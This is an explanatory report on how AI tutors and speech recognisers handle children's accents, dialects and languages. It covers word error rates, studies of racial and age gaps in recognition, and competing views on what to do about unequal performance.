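# Fairness of AI tutors across accents, dialects and languages

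## How AI tutors listen to, read and answer children

An AI tutor is AI software that teaches a child or gives practice by listening, marking, explaining or conversing. It responds to what the child says or writes, and children differ in how they speak and write. Pupils in one class may pronounce the same word differently, use different grammar at home, or still be learning the language of the lesson. A tutor that copes with only some of these children will mark correct readers wrong or reply to something a child never said, and the errors will tend to fall on the same children each time. Tutors also teach in languages other than English, and for many of those languages developers have far less material to build from.

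### Reading aloud, writing and conversation

Amira, a reading tutor for schools, listens to children read texts that the software already has. According to Amira Learning's *Amira Tutor User Manual* for the 2025–26 school year, the child picks one of five stories, waits for a microphone icon to turn green and reads aloud from the screen. One model analyses the speech for reading errors, and a second chooses the help based on the type of error, the text and the child's past performance. A child who sounds out a word but cannot say it whole may get help with blending the sounds, while a child who decodes well but stumbles on an unfamiliar word may get help with vocabulary. The software responds only to the mistakes it ranks as most worth correcting. When the story ends, the child sees a speed and an accuracy score.

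A tutor that already has the text can use speech verification, which checks whether recorded speech matches a given word or passage. Speech recognition is the more open task of turning speech into text without having the expected words in advance. One product may need both. In some stories at third-grade level and above, Amira asks open questions that the child answers by voice or by typing, and there is no printed text to compare with those answers. Schools also use this kind of software in reading screeners, which are short tests given to all pupils of an age to find those at risk of reading difficulty.

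Writing Coach, from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, marks essays. According to Khan Academy's *How do I use Writing Coach?*, the pupil studies the assignment, makes an outline and writes a draft. The software then checks whether the draft is complete, and prompts the pupil to write more if it is too short. It gives feedback on thesis, evidence, structure and language, in that order. The language feedback assesses whether the writing is "clear, precise, and appropriate". Judging what is appropriate requires some variety of English as a standard, so a sentence that follows the grammar of a child's home dialect could lose marks for language even if the argument is sound.

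Khan Academy's other tutor, Khanmigo, holds a conversation with the pupil, who can type or speak. When the pupil speaks, the software waits for a short pause, displays the speech as text and continues the conversation from that text, according to Khan Academy's *How to Use Speech-to-Text with Khanmigo*.

### From a spoken answer to a reply

Suppose a tutor asks why a puddle turned to ice, and a child says, "The puddle froze because the night was cold." In a pipeline, the answer passes through separate programs. First, the microphone records the sound. Noise from the next desk can spoil the recording, and software that treats a pause as the end of a turn may cut off a child who has stopped to think.

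The recording then goes to a speech recogniser. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), explains how a common type works. The program slices the sound into overlapping frames, one every hundredth of a second, and measures the energy in different frequency bands of each frame. An encoder turns these measurements into an internal representation. A decoder then produces the text piece by piece, basing each piece on the sound and the text so far. The recogniser is therefore more likely to produce word sequences that were common in its training data. This helps in a noisy room, but it also means the recogniser can replace what a child said with something more usual, and it helps little with pronunciations that were rare in the training recordings. Here the recogniser might output "the poodle froze because night was a coal".

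A language model receives that text and composes the reply. It has no access to the recording, and transcription discards the characteristics of the voice. *ChipChat* (2025) points out that early mistakes spread and grow along the chain. A capable language model may guess from its own question that the child meant a puddle, or it may start explaining coal. The model can also misjudge a perfectly transcribed answer if the grammar is unfamiliar. A program then turns the reply into speech, in a voice or language that the child may not follow. Khanmigo's on-screen text gives the child a chance to catch a bad transcript, but only if the child reads well enough.

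*When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025) calls this pipeline the simplest way to join speech to a language model, and *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports that most practical spoken systems still use it, even though each stage adds delay. Developers can also inspect the text between stages, and OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends the pipeline to those who want to store a transcript or run checks before the software replies.

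A speech language model takes in audio directly, without first transcribing it. *Ti-Audio* (2026), which presents such a model for Tibetan dialects, describes the usual design, in which a speech encoder already trained on many recordings converts the sound into the representation that the language model uses for meaning. This avoids transcription errors such as writing "cold" as "coal", and in principle lets the model use tone, hesitation and emphasis along with the words. But the encoder learned from particular voices and can represent an unfamiliar pronunciation badly. Such mistakes are harder to find because the reply is not based on a transcript that a teacher could read. Unlike a transcript, the audio also carries the child's accent to the model that judges the answer, and the accent may bias the judgement even when the model has every word right.

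The two designs differ less in practice than in theory. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech language models with matched pipelines and found that one, Ultravox, was almost indistinguishable from its pipeline, while another, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently. The models kept information about the voice internally but did not use it. Other systems mix the two designs. In OpenAI's GPT-Live, one model handles the spoken exchange and passes the reasoning to a separate model, so misunderstandings can also arise at the handover.

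### Accents, dialects and reading mistakes

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, and it often reflects a region or a first language. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. The standard variety is the one expected in schools, tests and official writing. Brown, Sibley and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of dialect use on a basic component of learning to read*, stress that a dialect becomes the standard because of demographic, economic and cultural circumstances, not linguistic ones.

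The most studied dialect in this research is African American English, which is rule-governed and spoken by many Black Americans. American Educator's *Teaching Reading to African American Children* (2021) describes children who use it at home and encounter the standard variety, General American English, mainly at school. Not every African American child speaks it, and those who speak it vary widely in how much they use its features.

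An English learner is a pupil classed by their school as still learning English. The term covers children with many first languages and very different levels of English. A low-resource language is one with little text or recorded speech available for training AI, no matter how many people speak it.

Speakers of African American English can drop the last consonant in certain word endings, so "cold" can sound like "coal". A child who reads "cold" aloud as "coal" may therefore have recognised the word, understood it and pronounced it correctly by the rules of the dialect. Brown and colleagues compare the unspoken d to the silent letters in "listen" and "comb", which no teacher expects a pupil to pronounce. Another child might say "coal" because they mistook one word for the other. The sound alone doesn't show which has happened, but it helps to know whether the child also drops the d in "told"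 and "old", and whether they understood the sentence.

The same problem occurs with Spanish-speaking children's vowels. *Speech Recognition Bias in the Classroom*, from Curriculum Associates, the company behind the SoapBox speech engine, gives the example of a bilingual child who reads "bit" with a vowel closer to the Spanish i. To many English speakers, this sounds close to "beat". The child has decoded the three letters correctly and used the nearest Spanish vowel.

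*8th Edition of Dynamic Indicators of Basic Early Literacy Skills (DIBELS®)* (Biancarosa, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) sets out how human examiners score a widely used American reading test. When a child reads a passage aloud, the examiner counts omitted words, substituted words and hesitations of more than three seconds as errors, but accepts a word that the child corrects within three seconds. The examiner does not penalise pronunciations that come from a consistent accent, dialect or articulation difference. For example, a child who always says "th" for "s", and so names the letter C as "thee", gets the point. Examiners should use professional judgement here, drawing on the child's responses and any prior knowledge of how the child speaks.

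Software also has to distinguish reading errors from accent and dialect, often for a child it has no earlier recordings of. Amira Learning says it designed its error model to do this. But many scoring tools start from a confidence score, which Curriculum Associates describes as a measure of how closely the pronunciation matches the speech in the training data. A low score can mean either that the child misread the word or that few of the training voices sounded like that child.

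### Counting the errors

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate. A person first writes down exactly what the speaker said. A program then lines up this correct transcript with the recogniser's output and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. For the child with the frozen puddle, the two versions line up like this:

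| Child said | the | puddle | froze | because | the | night | was | – | cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's output | the | poodle | froze | because | – | night | was | a | coal |
| Error | | S | | | D | | | I | S |

The child spoke eight words. The recogniser made two substitutions, one deletion and one insertion, so the word error rate is (2 + 1 + 1) / 8, or 50%.

The word error rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words, although it cannot substitute or delete more words than the child spoke. If a child answers "eleven" and the recogniser outputs "a lemon tree", it has made one substitution and two insertions for one spoken word, so the rate is 300%. Short answers, which are common in lessons, can easily produce rates this high.

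This formula counts every word equally, so the lost "the" counts as much as the false "coal", although only the second spoils the child's answer. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would generally like to give more weight to words that carry content, but have not found a measure that suits every use. Testers commonly clean up both texts before counting, for instance by removing "um" and "uh". Children hesitate often, so two published rates for children may differ partly because the testers cleaned the texts differently.

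Word error rate is also only an indirect measure of how well a tutor marks reading. If the page has "house" and a child reads "horse", the correct transcript is what the child said, "horse". A recogniser that outputs "house" has made one transcription error, and that error hides the child's mistake. For reading tutors, the more useful counts are false alarms, where the software marks a correctly read word as wrong, and misses, where it accepts a misread word as correct.

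Suppose a child reads 100 words, 90 of them correctly. If the software flags 9 of the 90 correct words, its false alarm rate is 10%. If it passes 4 of the 10 misread words, its miss rate is 40%. It then agrees with a careful human listener on 87 of the 100 words, while software that never flagged anything would agree on 90. A single accuracy figure can therefore hide the fact that a tutor catches few mistakes or keeps interrupting a good reader.

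A group gap is the difference, or the ratio, between a system's error rates for two groups of children. If the word error rate is 10% for one group and 20% for another, the gap is 10 percentage points as a difference and 2 as a ratio. If an update improves both rates, to 4% and 12%, the difference shrinks to 8 points but the ratio rises to 3. A company and its critics could then truthfully disagree about whether the gap had shrunk. The difference better indicates how many extra errors a child meets in a lesson, while the ratio shows how unevenly the remaining errors are spread between the groups.

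### Why children's speech is harder to recognise

Children have shorter vocal tracts than adults, so their speech resonates at higher frequencies. These resonances, called formants, are much of what distinguishes one vowel from another. Jurafsky and Martin describe Radio Rex, a toy dog from the 1920s that jumped when a spring responded to sound energy at 500 hertz, roughly the first formant of the vowel in "Rex". A small child's "Rex" would tend to put that energy at a higher frequency, so the toy would tend not to respond. Modern recognisers are far more flexible, but one trained on adult speech faces a similar mismatch. Pitch adds to the mismatch because children's voices are higher. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) explains that their voices drop during the teenage years until they match those of adults, so the mismatch changes as children grow.

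*Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026) describes children who substitute or skip sounds, or produce s and z with the tongue between the teeth. Children also vary substantially more than adults in how they pronounce the same word from one attempt to the next. Holmes (2025), in *How Speech Recognition Systems Struggle with Children's Voices*, also describes irregular pauses, false starts and unfinished sentences.

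Children learning to read also speak in ways that recordings of adults rarely capture. A beginner may stretch the first sound of "sun" while working out the rest, whisper part of a word, or say "c, a, t" before "cat". A teacher can tell that the child is decoding, but a recogniser designed for whole words may output three or four short ones, each of which counts as an insertion.

Developers can adapt a recogniser by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data from the intended users. This requires recordings of children, which are scarce because parents have to consent, researchers have to protect the children's privacy, and a five-year-old cannot record for hours as an adult can. The shortage is likely to be worse for children who speak a less common dialect or a low-resource language, since developers have to find speakers who are both young and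 from that group.

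## Five views on unequal performance

The shortage of children's recordings explains some of the unequal performance of AI tutors, and hardly anyone denies this. People disagree about how much it explains, how serious the remaining errors are, and what schools should do while developers work on them. Five views recur. They overlap more than the debate suggests, and several people hold two of them.

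### The gap is an engineering problem

Makers of reading tutors often attribute unequal errors to general-purpose speech recognition, which was trained mainly on adults speaking a standard variety. They argue that a system made for children doesn't have to have the same problem. Amira Learning's *Delivering Equity* (2026) makes this case at length. The company says that Amira only judges whether the child decoded the words on the page, rather than transcribing speech, which leaves fewer ways for accent and dialect to cause errors.

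Amira Learning deliberately over-represents in its training data the groups whose speech general systems handle badly. Half of the recordings for its speech layer come from schools where students of colour make up more than three-quarters of enrolment. Human annotators then mark the reading errors in a smaller set of recordings. The company tells them not to mark stable features of a child's speech, such as a young child's w for r, and a model trained on those labels should learn to ignore them too. When a score still looks wrong, the company almost always blames poor audio, inaccurate class rosters or misuse of the software.

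Curriculum Associates' *Learner Centered Exemplar* (2025) makes a similar case for the SoapBox engine. The company's AI lab, formerly SoapBox Labs, has been building the engine since 2013 for children as young as two. The developers train it on millions of samples chosen to cover different dialects, speaking styles and English learners. Amelia Kelly, the company's vice president of data science, says AI "doesn't work" unless it works equally for every student.

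The strengths of this view are that it identifies causes a developer can act on and makes claims that outsiders can check. Amira Learning reports that its scores agree closely with those of human listeners for every group, though it largely produced these figures itself. Supporters of this view can also point out, as critics can overlook, that a school that rejects a listening tutor will use some other test, which may be no fairer.

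But the argument does not extend to open spoken answers or essays. Amira Learning also concedes that the software does not completely discount accent and dialect when a feature is indistinguishable from a reading error. Reading "cold" as "coal" can be such a case, so the concession applies to some of the children the dispute is about.

### No tutor without proof that it works

Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, a study from ETH Zurich, tested language models on four teaching tasks in English and six other languages. They judge that the models do reasonably well in most languages, and they do not call for a halt to their use. But they advise anyone planning to teach with a model to check first that it works for the intended task in the target language, because performance does not carry over reliably. One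 model that tutored reasonably in some languages failed completely in Czech, so a good demonstration in English is little evidence that a model will work in a Czech school.

Shauna Knox worked on child exploitation at the US Department of Education and now runs a design and research company. In an opinion article in The Hechinger Report in September 2026, she argues that no AI tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children should be eligible for a school district contract until it passes a bias test. She also argues that districts should test the tool again while children use it, because these systems change after the sale.

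Knox argues from history that protections left out at the start do not get added later. Schools let phones into classrooms for about 15 years before states began ordering them out, and the early rules of the commercial internet protected platforms before children. Her other argument is legal. Until recently, statistical proof that a tool harmed one group of children more than another could get it removed from schools. The Department of Education has withdrawn the rule that allowed this, and its civil rights office will act only on proof of intent to discriminate. Since nobody intends a model to be biased, a district that skips the test before buying may have no later chance to force a biased tool out.

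*Urban AI Unlocked* (2026), from the University of Southern California's Rossier School of Education, also puts the burden of proof on those who want to adopt AI. It recommends that districts treat high-risk AI as an exception that needs explicit justification, and make bias and performance checks a minimum requirement.

Gupta and colleagues would check whether a tutor is good enough in a given language, while Knox would check whether it treats comparable children alike. A tutor that explains fractions equally badly to everyone would pass Knox's check but fail the other. Either check takes resources, and Knox writes that almost no district has the staff, training or technology to fulfil its duty of care. For a language with few speakers, a sound test may also need recordings or marked answers that do not yet exist. Strictly requiring such a test would then keep tutors away from children who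 have few other sources of help.

### Access comes first

To measure how fluently a child reads aloud, a trained person has to listen to that child for several minutes and then score the reading. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Literacy Assessment in West Africa*, point out that the region's large classes and scattered rural schools make this hard to do regularly. Even the largest assessment programmes run infrequently and reach a small fraction of a country's students. Teachers may therefore not know which pupils cannot decode the words and which can decode them but do not understand the language.

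The team tested free, publicly available speech models on recordings of Ghanaian students aged 13 to 18. It chose not to fine-tune the models because many school systems lack the skill and money to do so.

RobotsMali, an AI laboratory in Bamako, makes a similar case for Bambara, a Malian language. In *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading in Bambara*, Dembele, Diarra and colleagues (2026) cite a World Bank and UNESCO estimate that 90% of Malian children of late-primary age are not proficient readers. Partly funded by UNICEF, they built a reading app whose speech models can run offline on moderately priced phones.

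Henkel and colleagues list bias against underrepresented accents and the restriction to English among the limits of their work. Dembele and colleagues endorse such a tool "provided it is adapted" to the language, the reading material and the children. Neither team claims that access should outrank accuracy, so that view needs a further argument.

Suppose a tutor adds ten weeks of progress a year for a child whose speech it handles well and four weeks for a child whose speech it handles badly. The second child makes six weeks less progress than with a tutor that handled both children's speech well, but four weeks more than with no tutor. If a school waits for a better product, that child loses those four weeks for every year of waiting. The wait could be long, because most of the large new collections of African speech still focus on adults, according to *How artificial intelligence is shaping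 foundational learning assessments in Africa*, from ADEA, an association for African education.

The argument fails if the second child actually loses out, because false corrections put the child off reading or a teacher trusts a wrong score. Even if both children gain, the gap between them grows by six weeks each year. In *Why AI can't transform classrooms until it learns local languages*, an article for the development news site Devex, Edwards (2025) warns that without major investment in local languages, AI could also widen global gaps in learning.

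### The fault lies in treating one variety as correct

Petscher and Patton Terry, two reading researchers at Florida State University, wrote in *Speech Recognition in Education* (2020) that "Black children are not broken and neither is the AI." They meant that speech software does what its designers built it to do, so the fault may lie in the design. They compare the call for more Black volunteers in speech studies to decades of programmes that set out to "fix" Black children's achievement. Both leave unquestioned the assumption that there is one right way to speak. They agree that missing recordings are part of the cause, but they also want models that represent the patterns of dialects such as African American English, and scores that allow for them.

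More data might not be enough if annotators still apply the standard that caused the problem. For example, a developer might add a thousand hours of African American children reading aloud and have annotators mark an error whenever a child pronounces "cold" as "coal". The model would then penalise that pronunciation more reliably than before.

Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, take the argument well beyond one dialect. They describe design choices as "linguistic policies", since a choice about which varieties to support, or what to count as correct, can work like a language policy even if nobody wrote one. They look for such policies in three places:

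- Training data lean towards languages with institutional power, in many countries because colonial governments imposed those languages and later documents followed suit.
- The word error rate presupposes a single correct transcript, even where a dialect has no standard spelling or a speaker mixes languages.
- A recogniser's expectations about likely word sequences can lower its confidence in a Nairobi speaker who moves between Swahili and English, however fluent the speaker is.

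They would give communities the authority to define what counts as accurate, write the labelling rules and control their own recordings. Communities could also decide that a system should not process certain speech at all. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, had already argued that fairness depends on who governs and evaluates a system as well as on how well engineers tune it. Of the 44 papers they reviewed, 31 came from machine learning and language processing and only two from linguistics. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) locates the same preference for standard English in how language models' training text is selected and filtered, and in the later training that shapes their answers.

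Sociolinguists add that error rates don't capture all of the harm. Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed adult speakers of underrepresented varieties in four parts of the United States for *This Wasn't Made for Me*. Many understood that developers had not built the technology for people like them, but some still blamed themselves when it failed. One participant reported putting on a "white voice" for Siri. If this works, the word error rate falls, but it doesn't reflect the speaker's extra effort. The survey covered only adults, so it doesn't show whether children respond in the same way.

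This view is more persuasive as a diagnosis of the problem than as a plan for fixing it. A developer who accepts it still needs recordings, and members of a community may disagree about its norms. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a few representatives can take control of a consultation, and that a company can hold one only for show.

### Children need a bridge to the school variety

A tutor could accept every dialect pronunciation and still leave a child struggling with books. Julie Washington, a speech-language pathologist, and Mark Seidenberg, a psychologist, explain in American Educator that learning to read is mainly learning to understand spoken language in a new form, and that school books use General American English.

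In a phonics lesson on "gold", a child who pronounces all four sounds can match each letter to a sound. A child who says "gole" has to connect one spelling with two pronunciations, the teacher's and their own, and may be confused again when "goal" comes up. Washington and Seidenberg simulated this with computer models that learned to link spellings to sounds. A model that also had to learn dialect pronunciations for half the words succeeded, but took much longer. Washington and Seidenberg infer that children who speak a dialect have more to learn and need more time and practice.

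Washington and Seidenberg insist that the two varieties are linguistically equal, and that learning one does not mean unlearning the other. They describe a teacher who corrected a third-grader called Joey in front of the class for reading "street" as "skreet", and kept at it until he was mumbling and afraid of the next mistake. They think the teacher should have made a note and later taught the sound to the whole class. When a younger child says "This my backpack", a teacher can answer, "Yes, this IS your backpack." In their view, a teacher who never responds to the home variety is not being neutral either, because the child still learns from that what the teacher expects.

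The philosopher Jennifer Morton considers it a form of inequality that one group must adapt to another's language to thrive. She still concludes that knowing both varieties is the best response to imperfect circumstances. One could accept that conclusion for a particular child and still object to software that requires the same adaptation of millions of children while the standard remains unchanged.

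Washington and Seidenberg write about teachers, so applying their advice to tutors takes some interpretation. The natural way to apply it would be for a tutor to accept "coal" for "cold" when it scores reading, and teach the final d at another time.

### Which views fit together

The engineering view and the criticism of a single standard are compatible. Curriculum Associates wants a speech tool to accept both "aks" and "ask", and wants teachers to be able to override its decisions. Some people are also connected to both views. SoapBox Labs' *Equity in Voice Technology* (2020) reported that Petscher and his Florida colleagues were using the company's speech technology and had so far seen no bias with diverse accents and dialects, although this is a vendor's summary of a partner's experience. Two months later, SoapBox Labs' *Bias in Education* (2020) recommended the Florida essay to readers.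 The essay itself is hopeful about speech verification, suggesting that it could make scoring more objective than human listeners do. The remaining dispute is over who decides what counts as correct. A company that consults teachers still makes that decision itself, while Cunningham and colleagues would give it to the speakers.

Testing and access also go together more often than the slogans suggest. Knox criticises blanket bans because they remove useful tools along with harmful ones, and Dembele and colleagues adapted their app and tried it in classrooms before supporting its continued use. The two views conflict when nobody can run a sound test soon and no teacher has time to listen to each child, because somebody then has to choose between an unproven tutor and none.

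Makers of AI tutors can also endorse testing and say that their products have passed. Amira Learning points to reviews by state agencies, but says that a comprehensive evaluation would require separate error analyses by accent, and that this work is ongoing.

The claim that developers have largely closed the gap is harder to reconcile with the claim that accuracy figures cannot show whether they have. If annotators decide what counts as a misreading, a tutor that agrees with them has applied their standard consistently, but the standard itself still has to be justified.

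### The questions that divide them

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Others depend on what people value, and would survive any amount of data.

1. Does speech recognition make more errors with some children than with others? This is a question of fact, and the engineering view needs the gap to be small in systems made for children.
2. Do reading tutors score children fairly when they know the text? This is a question of fact once people agree on what a misreading is, and that agreement involves a value judgement.
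3. Do AI models grade accent and dialect instead of content? For a spoken explanation in science, this is a question of fact. For an essay, teachers first have to decide whether standard grammar is part of what they want to grade.
4. Do AI tutors teach as well in other languages as in English? This is a question of fact, with an answer that may differ for each language and task.
5. Does a less accurate tutor help or harm a child? The effect on the child is a fact, and the case for access depends on it. Whether gains for everyone justify a wider gap is a question of value.
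6. Which pronunciations and languages should a tutor accept and teach? This is mostly a question of value, although the case for a bridge also rests on the factual claim that command of the school variety helps children read.
7. What reduces the gaps? This is a question of fact, and it divides those who would collect more recordings from those who would change the labels or the design.
8. Who should test a tutor, and what does a sound test require? What a given test can detect is a fact. Who should pay for it, and whether children may use a tutor that nobody has tested yet, are questions of value.

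## Whether speech recognition makes more errors with some children

When a child explains in their own words why a puddle froze, the recogniser has to work out every word without a text to check against. There is good evidence that general-purpose recognisers do this less accurately for some groups of speakers than for others. Most of that evidence comes from adults, however, and the size of the gaps among children is much less clear.

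### Black and white adults in 2020

The best-known test is now old, but later researchers still borrow its design. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran recorded interviews through commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The interviewees, whose average age was 45, were 73 Black speakers from three places in the eastern United States and 42 white speakers from two places in California. The team cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched Black and white speakers' snippets by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length, which left 2,141 snippets from each group.

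The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Every system's error rate was nearly twice as high for Black speakers, including that of Microsoft's, the most accurate (27% against 15%). If a transcript with an error rate above 50% counts as useless, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Koenecke and colleagues then asked whether the errors came from the speakers' words or from the sound of their speech. The systems' vocabularies covered 98 to 99% of the words that either group used, and publicly available language models predicted the Black speakers' word sequences slightly better. Yet the gap in errors was just as large on short phrases that Black and white speakers had both said, which suggests that the sound was the cause. The number of dialect features also mattered. Speakers from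 Rochester, New York, used few features of African American English, and the systems transcribed their speech about as accurately as that of the white Californians.

Recognisers have improved a great deal since then. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on Americans who all read the same prompted sentences. All nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. That is a gap of under 6 percentage points, compared with 16 in the earlier study, but the error rate for Black speakers was about three times the rate for white speakers, compared with less than twice in the earlier study. The two studies are not directly comparable, because read sentences are easier to transcribe than interviews.

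### Whether poor recordings explain the gap

The recordings of Black and white speakers in the 2020 study came from two separate collections, so differences in equipment could have produced some of the gap. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) tested this in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* using Whisper, a freely available recogniser from OpenAI. Whisper's error rate was 56% on interviews from Princeville, North Carolina, where the interviewers had used tape recorders, and 25 to 27% on interviews with Black speakers from two places in Georgia. Its error rate was 29% on 316 utterances from a documentary, filmed with professional equipment, in which Princeville residents talk about everyday topics.

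This is a serious problem for the 2020 result, because Princeville also had the most dialect features and the highest error rates. The quality of the tape may have caused some of the errors that seemed to come from dialect. But Li and colleagues had no white speakers recorded on similar tape, and 316 utterances from one film are a small sample. They showed that recording quality can double an error rate, but not how much of the racial gap it explains.

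*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared groups under the same conditions, using one collection of consistently recorded speech from the Pacific Northwest. Sixteen adults read words in a fixed phrase, and four commercial systems transcribed them in 2022. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for ChicanX speakers, who are of Mexican descent. IBM's system made as many errors with African American speakers as with white speakers.

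Scott and colleagues still found gaps when the recordings were alike, but each group had only four people. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, estimate that detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes about 35 speakers per group, given typical variation between speakers. Recording more speech from the same few people helps only a little. Scott and colleagues report that their differences are statistically significant, but their study is too small to settle the objection on its own.

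Herron and colleagues also point out that people in some groups are more likely to speak to a recogniser in noisy places or through old equipment. A test under equal conditions isolates the effect of the voice, but it won't predict how a tutor performs for a child with a cheap headset in a crowded classroom, who is affected by the errors whatever their cause.

### From a wrong transcript to a wrong rating

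Real lessons provide a better answer to the recording objection. *It feels like we’re not meeting the criteria* (Ezema, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) studies adults who tutor small groups of ninth-graders in maths online, for a nonprofit that serves low-income US schools. Whisper transcribes what the tutors say. A second program searches the transcript for "talk moves", such as asking a student to explain their reasoning, and the tutors get the results as feedback on their teaching.

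The team matched 6,286 utterances from 18 Black tutors with as many from 16 white tutors, based on the tutors' pronouns and approximate age, utterance length and background noise level. Whisper's word error rate was 48% for the Black tutors and 39% for the white tutors. The team then compared 3,042 pairs of identical short phrases, each said by a Black tutor and a white tutor at similar noise levels. It cut the phrases out of their recordings so that Whisper could not use the surrounding words, and the error rates were 58% and 52%. Background noise and word choice can't easily explain this remaining gap, although noise level is only one aspect of recording quality and the sample of 34 tutors is small.

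The errors carried over into the ratings. Experts who read human transcripts had marked the talk moves by hand, which gave a standard for comparison:

| Share of utterances with a talk move | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by experts | 27.1% | 23.3% |
| Found by the program in human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| Found by the program in Whisper's transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% |

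With human transcripts, the program found more talk moves among the Black tutors. So had the experts, although their difference fell just short of statistical significance. With Whisper's transcripts, the difference almost disappeared. Anyone who checked the system by comparing average ratings would have found them nearly equal and concluded that the system was fair, even though the Black tutors had lost more of the credit they had earned than the other tutors had.

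Ezema and colleagues tried two fixes. First, they fine-tuned Whisper on about 8,000 utterances from each group. On the test recordings, its error rate fell from 44% to 35% for Black tutors and from 32% to 28% for white tutors, so the difference shrank from 12 points to 7. The rating program's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.51 to 0.58 for Black tutors and stayed at 0.54 for white tutors. Accuracy for Black tutors was still well below the 0.66 it reached with human transcripts. Second, they trained the rating program on faulty transcripts as well as good ones, which narrowed the gap mostly by making the program worse for white tutors.

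An AI tutor that judges a child's spoken explanation may use the same chain of programs, so children could lose credit in the same way, though Ezema and colleagues did not test this.

### Pronunciation and grammar

The matched phrases show that differences in sound contribute to recognition errors, but they can't rule out an effect of grammar, because both groups say the same words. Koenecke and colleagues had already noticed that "he a pastor" was much harder for language models to predict than "he's a pastor".

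Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, measured the effects of pronunciation and grammar on speech recognition separately. For pronunciation, they studied the dropped final consonant that makes "cold" sound like "coal", and for grammar, the missing "is" or "are" in sentences like "She happy". They ran 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers through five recognisers. They used age only as a control, so the study does not give separate results for children.

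All five systems had word error rates 10 to 14 percentage points higher on utterances where "is" or "are" was missing. A dropped consonant raised the rate by at most about 3 points, and for four of the five systems that effect disappeared when the analysis counted each utterance only once. When the two features occurred together, their effects added up, with no sign that either made the other worse.

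All five systems were less likely to transcribe a word correctly when the speaker dropped a consonant from it. The error rate of the whole utterance barely moved because the recogniser usually got the other words right. But a child may answer a tutor with a single word, such as "cold" when asked what the night was like, and an error on that word loses the whole answer.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain for two reasons. First, the recognisers were small or old, and the version of Whisper was the smallest available. Second, Mojarad and Tang used software to label the dropped consonants. It agreed with one human annotator on 64% of a sample and with another on 41%, while the two annotators agreed with each other on only 60%. Labels this unreliable probably make the effect of pronunciation look smaller than it is.

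### Tests with children

Alkadri, Desouki and Al Jallad (2025, *Arabic Little STT*) recorded 288 Syrian children aged 6 to 13 speaking Levantine Arabic in their classrooms, then transcribed the 355 recordings with eight versions of Whisper. The best version, large-v3, had a word error rate of 66%, or roughly two errors for every three words.

They contrast this with an error rate below 20% for adults, but that comparison is too favourable to the adults. The adult figure of 16% comes from an earlier version of Whisper, large-v2, tested on one collection of read speech. On a second collection of adults reading aloud, large-v2 had an error rate of 54%, compared with 82% on the children. The children's error rate was therefore between 28 and 66 percentage points higher, depending on which adults are used for comparison. The children were also speaking a dialect while classmates talked in the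 background, so the study cannot separate the effect of age from those of dialect and noise. It does show that a tutor built on Whisper would have received very little usable text in those classrooms.

Speech recognition can also make many errors with American pupils. Southwell and Ward, in *Tackling Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, report that models trained on adults had an error rate of 8% for adults and up to 56% for ninth-graders. A model trained on elementary school pupils had an error rate of about 9% for children of that age and 46% for ninth-graders. Southwell and Ward attribute this to age, but age probably doesn't fully explain it, because ninth-graders' voices are closer to adult voices than younger children's are. Differences between the recordings may explain much of the increase. Neither comparison separates the pupils by accent or dialect.

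An accent may increase speech recognition errors more for children than for adults, and the most direct evidence found on this comes from Dutch. Herron and colleagues cite research by Feng and co-authors that compared speakers from the Netherlands with speakers from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The gap in errors between the regions was largest among children and teenagers and smallest among older adults. If that holds elsewhere, tests on adults understate the gaps that children experience. However, Herron and colleagues warn that some conclusions in this research are based on small numbers of speakers.

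JASMIN-CGN, a Dutch speech collection, includes children, older people and non-native speakers. *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper* (2025) used it to compare speakers by age and by how close to native their Dutch was. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) tested several recognisers, but the only JASMIN-CGN speakers it included were native speakers aged 7 to 11. Its results therefore don't show how well those recognisers would handle a pupil who is still learning Dutch.

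### Whether larger models will close the gap

Many developers expect these gaps to fade as they train larger models on more speech. Whether the evidence supports this expectation depends partly on how one measures the gaps.

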